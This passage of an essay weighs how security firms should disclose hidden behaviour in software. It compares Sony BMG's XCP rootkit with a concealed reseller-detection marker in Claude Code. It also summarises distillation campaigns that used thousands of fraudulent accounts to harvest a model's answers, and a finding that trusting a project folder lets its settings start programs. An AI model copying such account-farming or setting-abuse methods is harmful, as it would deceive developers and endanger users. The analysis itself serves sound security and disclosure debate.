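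Version numbers don't help when the developer changes a setting on its server, as xAI did when it stopped Grok Build's uploads. In such cases the firm could report both what the software can do and what it did on the day of the test. For example, "Can upload whole projects; did not do so on 14 July" would stay true even if xAI reversed the setting.

Malwarebytes suggested that developers avoid automatic updates of AI tools without at least a quick review. This is reasonable for a company with staff to do the reviews, but risky for everyone else, because a postponed update may contain a security fix. Home users would be better off with a security product that watches for the behaviour itself, such as a programming tool sending gigabytes in the background, whatever the tool's version. The behaviour rule has its clearest advantage here, since the security firm doesn't have to judge the program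 again after every update.

### Can a developer have a good reason for secrecy?

AI developers have a stronger argument for some secrecy than Sony BMG had. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using its answers to train their own models. The companies reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed this traffic with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

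These opponents also adapted quickly. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company that reacts so fast would presumably remove an openly documented marker within days. A reseller could easily remove it, because it receives the user's request before passing it on to Anthropic. The marker in Claude Code worked only as long as resellers took it for normal punctuation.

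Hale (2026), in *China warns users of alleged 'security backdoor vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code*, reported that Anthropic defended the marker as a security necessity. "Necessity" is too strong, because Anthropic launched the marker in March, after announcing in February that it had traced the three campaigns through internet addresses, request details and other clues. The marker may have caught resellers that the other methods missed, but Anthropic has published no figures showing this.

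Anthropic also replied that it had never authorised anyone in China to use Claude Code (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks*). That is a good answer to a Chinese customer who complains about losing access, but a weaker one to a complaint about hidden signals, because the marker could also affect people elsewhere who used a listed reseller, perhaps without knowing that it was unauthorised. A security firm also still has a duty to a customer who has breached Anthropic's terms. Sony BMG could have said that XCP hid files to target people who copied music illegally, but those people also needed to know that files were being hidden on their computers.

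A developer can keep a detection method secret without hiding that detection takes place. Anthropic had already mentioned "behavioral fingerprinting systems" that look for suspicious patterns in requests in its February announcement. It could have told Claude Code's users that the program checks for unauthorised resale and may send Anthropic the result. It could also have listed the kinds of data involved, such as the time zone, without revealing which apostrophe meant what. The drawback is that this would have warned some resellers to look for a signal, but the February announcement had already given them reason to expect one.

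A security firm could apply the same distinction. If the developer has disclosed the check and the data it collects, the firm need not publish the technical details, but if the developer has hidden the check itself, the firm should tell its customers. The wording also matters. The Chinese database warned of a "severe threat". Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did*, a post on a security vendor's site, describes what the code could do, which is less alarming but gives readers information they can act on.

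### Should the firm tell the developer first?

Security researchers who report a flaw privately often give the maker a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in many companies' software, normally allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, allows 45 days. The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry, and reporting privately keeps the details from attackers until customers can protect themselves.

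In October 2005 F-Secure kept quiet about XCP for similar reasons, but people went on buying the discs. If F-Secure first contacted Sony BMG on 4 October, a 45-day deadline would have ended on 18 November, and a 90-day deadline on 2 January 2006, after the Christmas sales. Under either deadline, some customers would have put the discs in their PCs during the wait without knowing what they did.

The usual disclosure deadlines are designed for mistakes that the maker wants to fix. With undisclosed behaviour, the maker already knows what its program does, but the customer doesn't. A 90-day wait would mainly have protected Anthropic from embarrassment, because publishing the location of Claude Desktop's browser file gave attackers very little and let users decide whether to keep the app.

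XCP was both an undisclosed program and a security hole, so F-Secure could have split its announcement. It could have warned customers at once that certain Sony BMG discs installed hidden software, and withheld the "$sys$" prefix until a fix was ready. Customers didn't need to know the prefix to avoid the discs. F-Secure did something similar with Sony's USB drives in 2007, when it published its findings but withheld the most dangerous detail.

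The prefix would not have stayed secret for long, because once the warning was out, a virus writer could have bought a disc and found it. The first malware to use the cloak appeared about ten days after Russinovich had published every detail, so secrecy might have gained customers a few days or weeks. Even that short delay is worth having if secrecy doesn't harm customers, and under a split announcement it would have harmed them very little.

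In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial for ordinary flaws in which it names the maker and the product within about a week of reporting one, but withholds the technical details. For software that conceals its activity, a security firm should do the same and also tell customers what they can do in the meantime, such as uninstalling the program or keeping it away from confidential files.

A security firm still has reason to contact the developer before issuing any warning, because it may have misunderstood a feature and a wrong accusation can do lasting damage. A day or two is usually enough to check the facts, though not to design a fix. Malwarebytes asked Anthropic about the browser file and published without waiting for a response, which was reasonable because Hanff had already made the findings public. The 72-hour deadline in the letter Hanff posted on That Privacy Guy came after publication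 and was a threat of legal action, so it is little guide to how long a security firm should keep a finding private.

A long wait is also pointless if the developer sees nothing to fix. Adversa AI reports that, in Anthropic's view, a user who clicks to trust a folder has agreed to everything in the project's settings, so the programs that then start are working as designed. Adversa AI accepted that Anthropic could draw the boundary there, but objected that users did not know what they were agreeing to. If a developer gives a security firm this kind of answer on the second day of a 90-day wait, customers gain nothing if the firm waits the remaining 88 days.

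Where a real flaw justifies some delay, the firm should set the date in advance and tell the developer that the date won't change without a specific reason, such as a patch due the following week. This matters more for firms that depend on the developer's models, because each request for a little more time will come from a company they want to please. F-Secure tied its report on XCP to the release of an uninstaller, which let First 4 Internet decide how long customers would wait.
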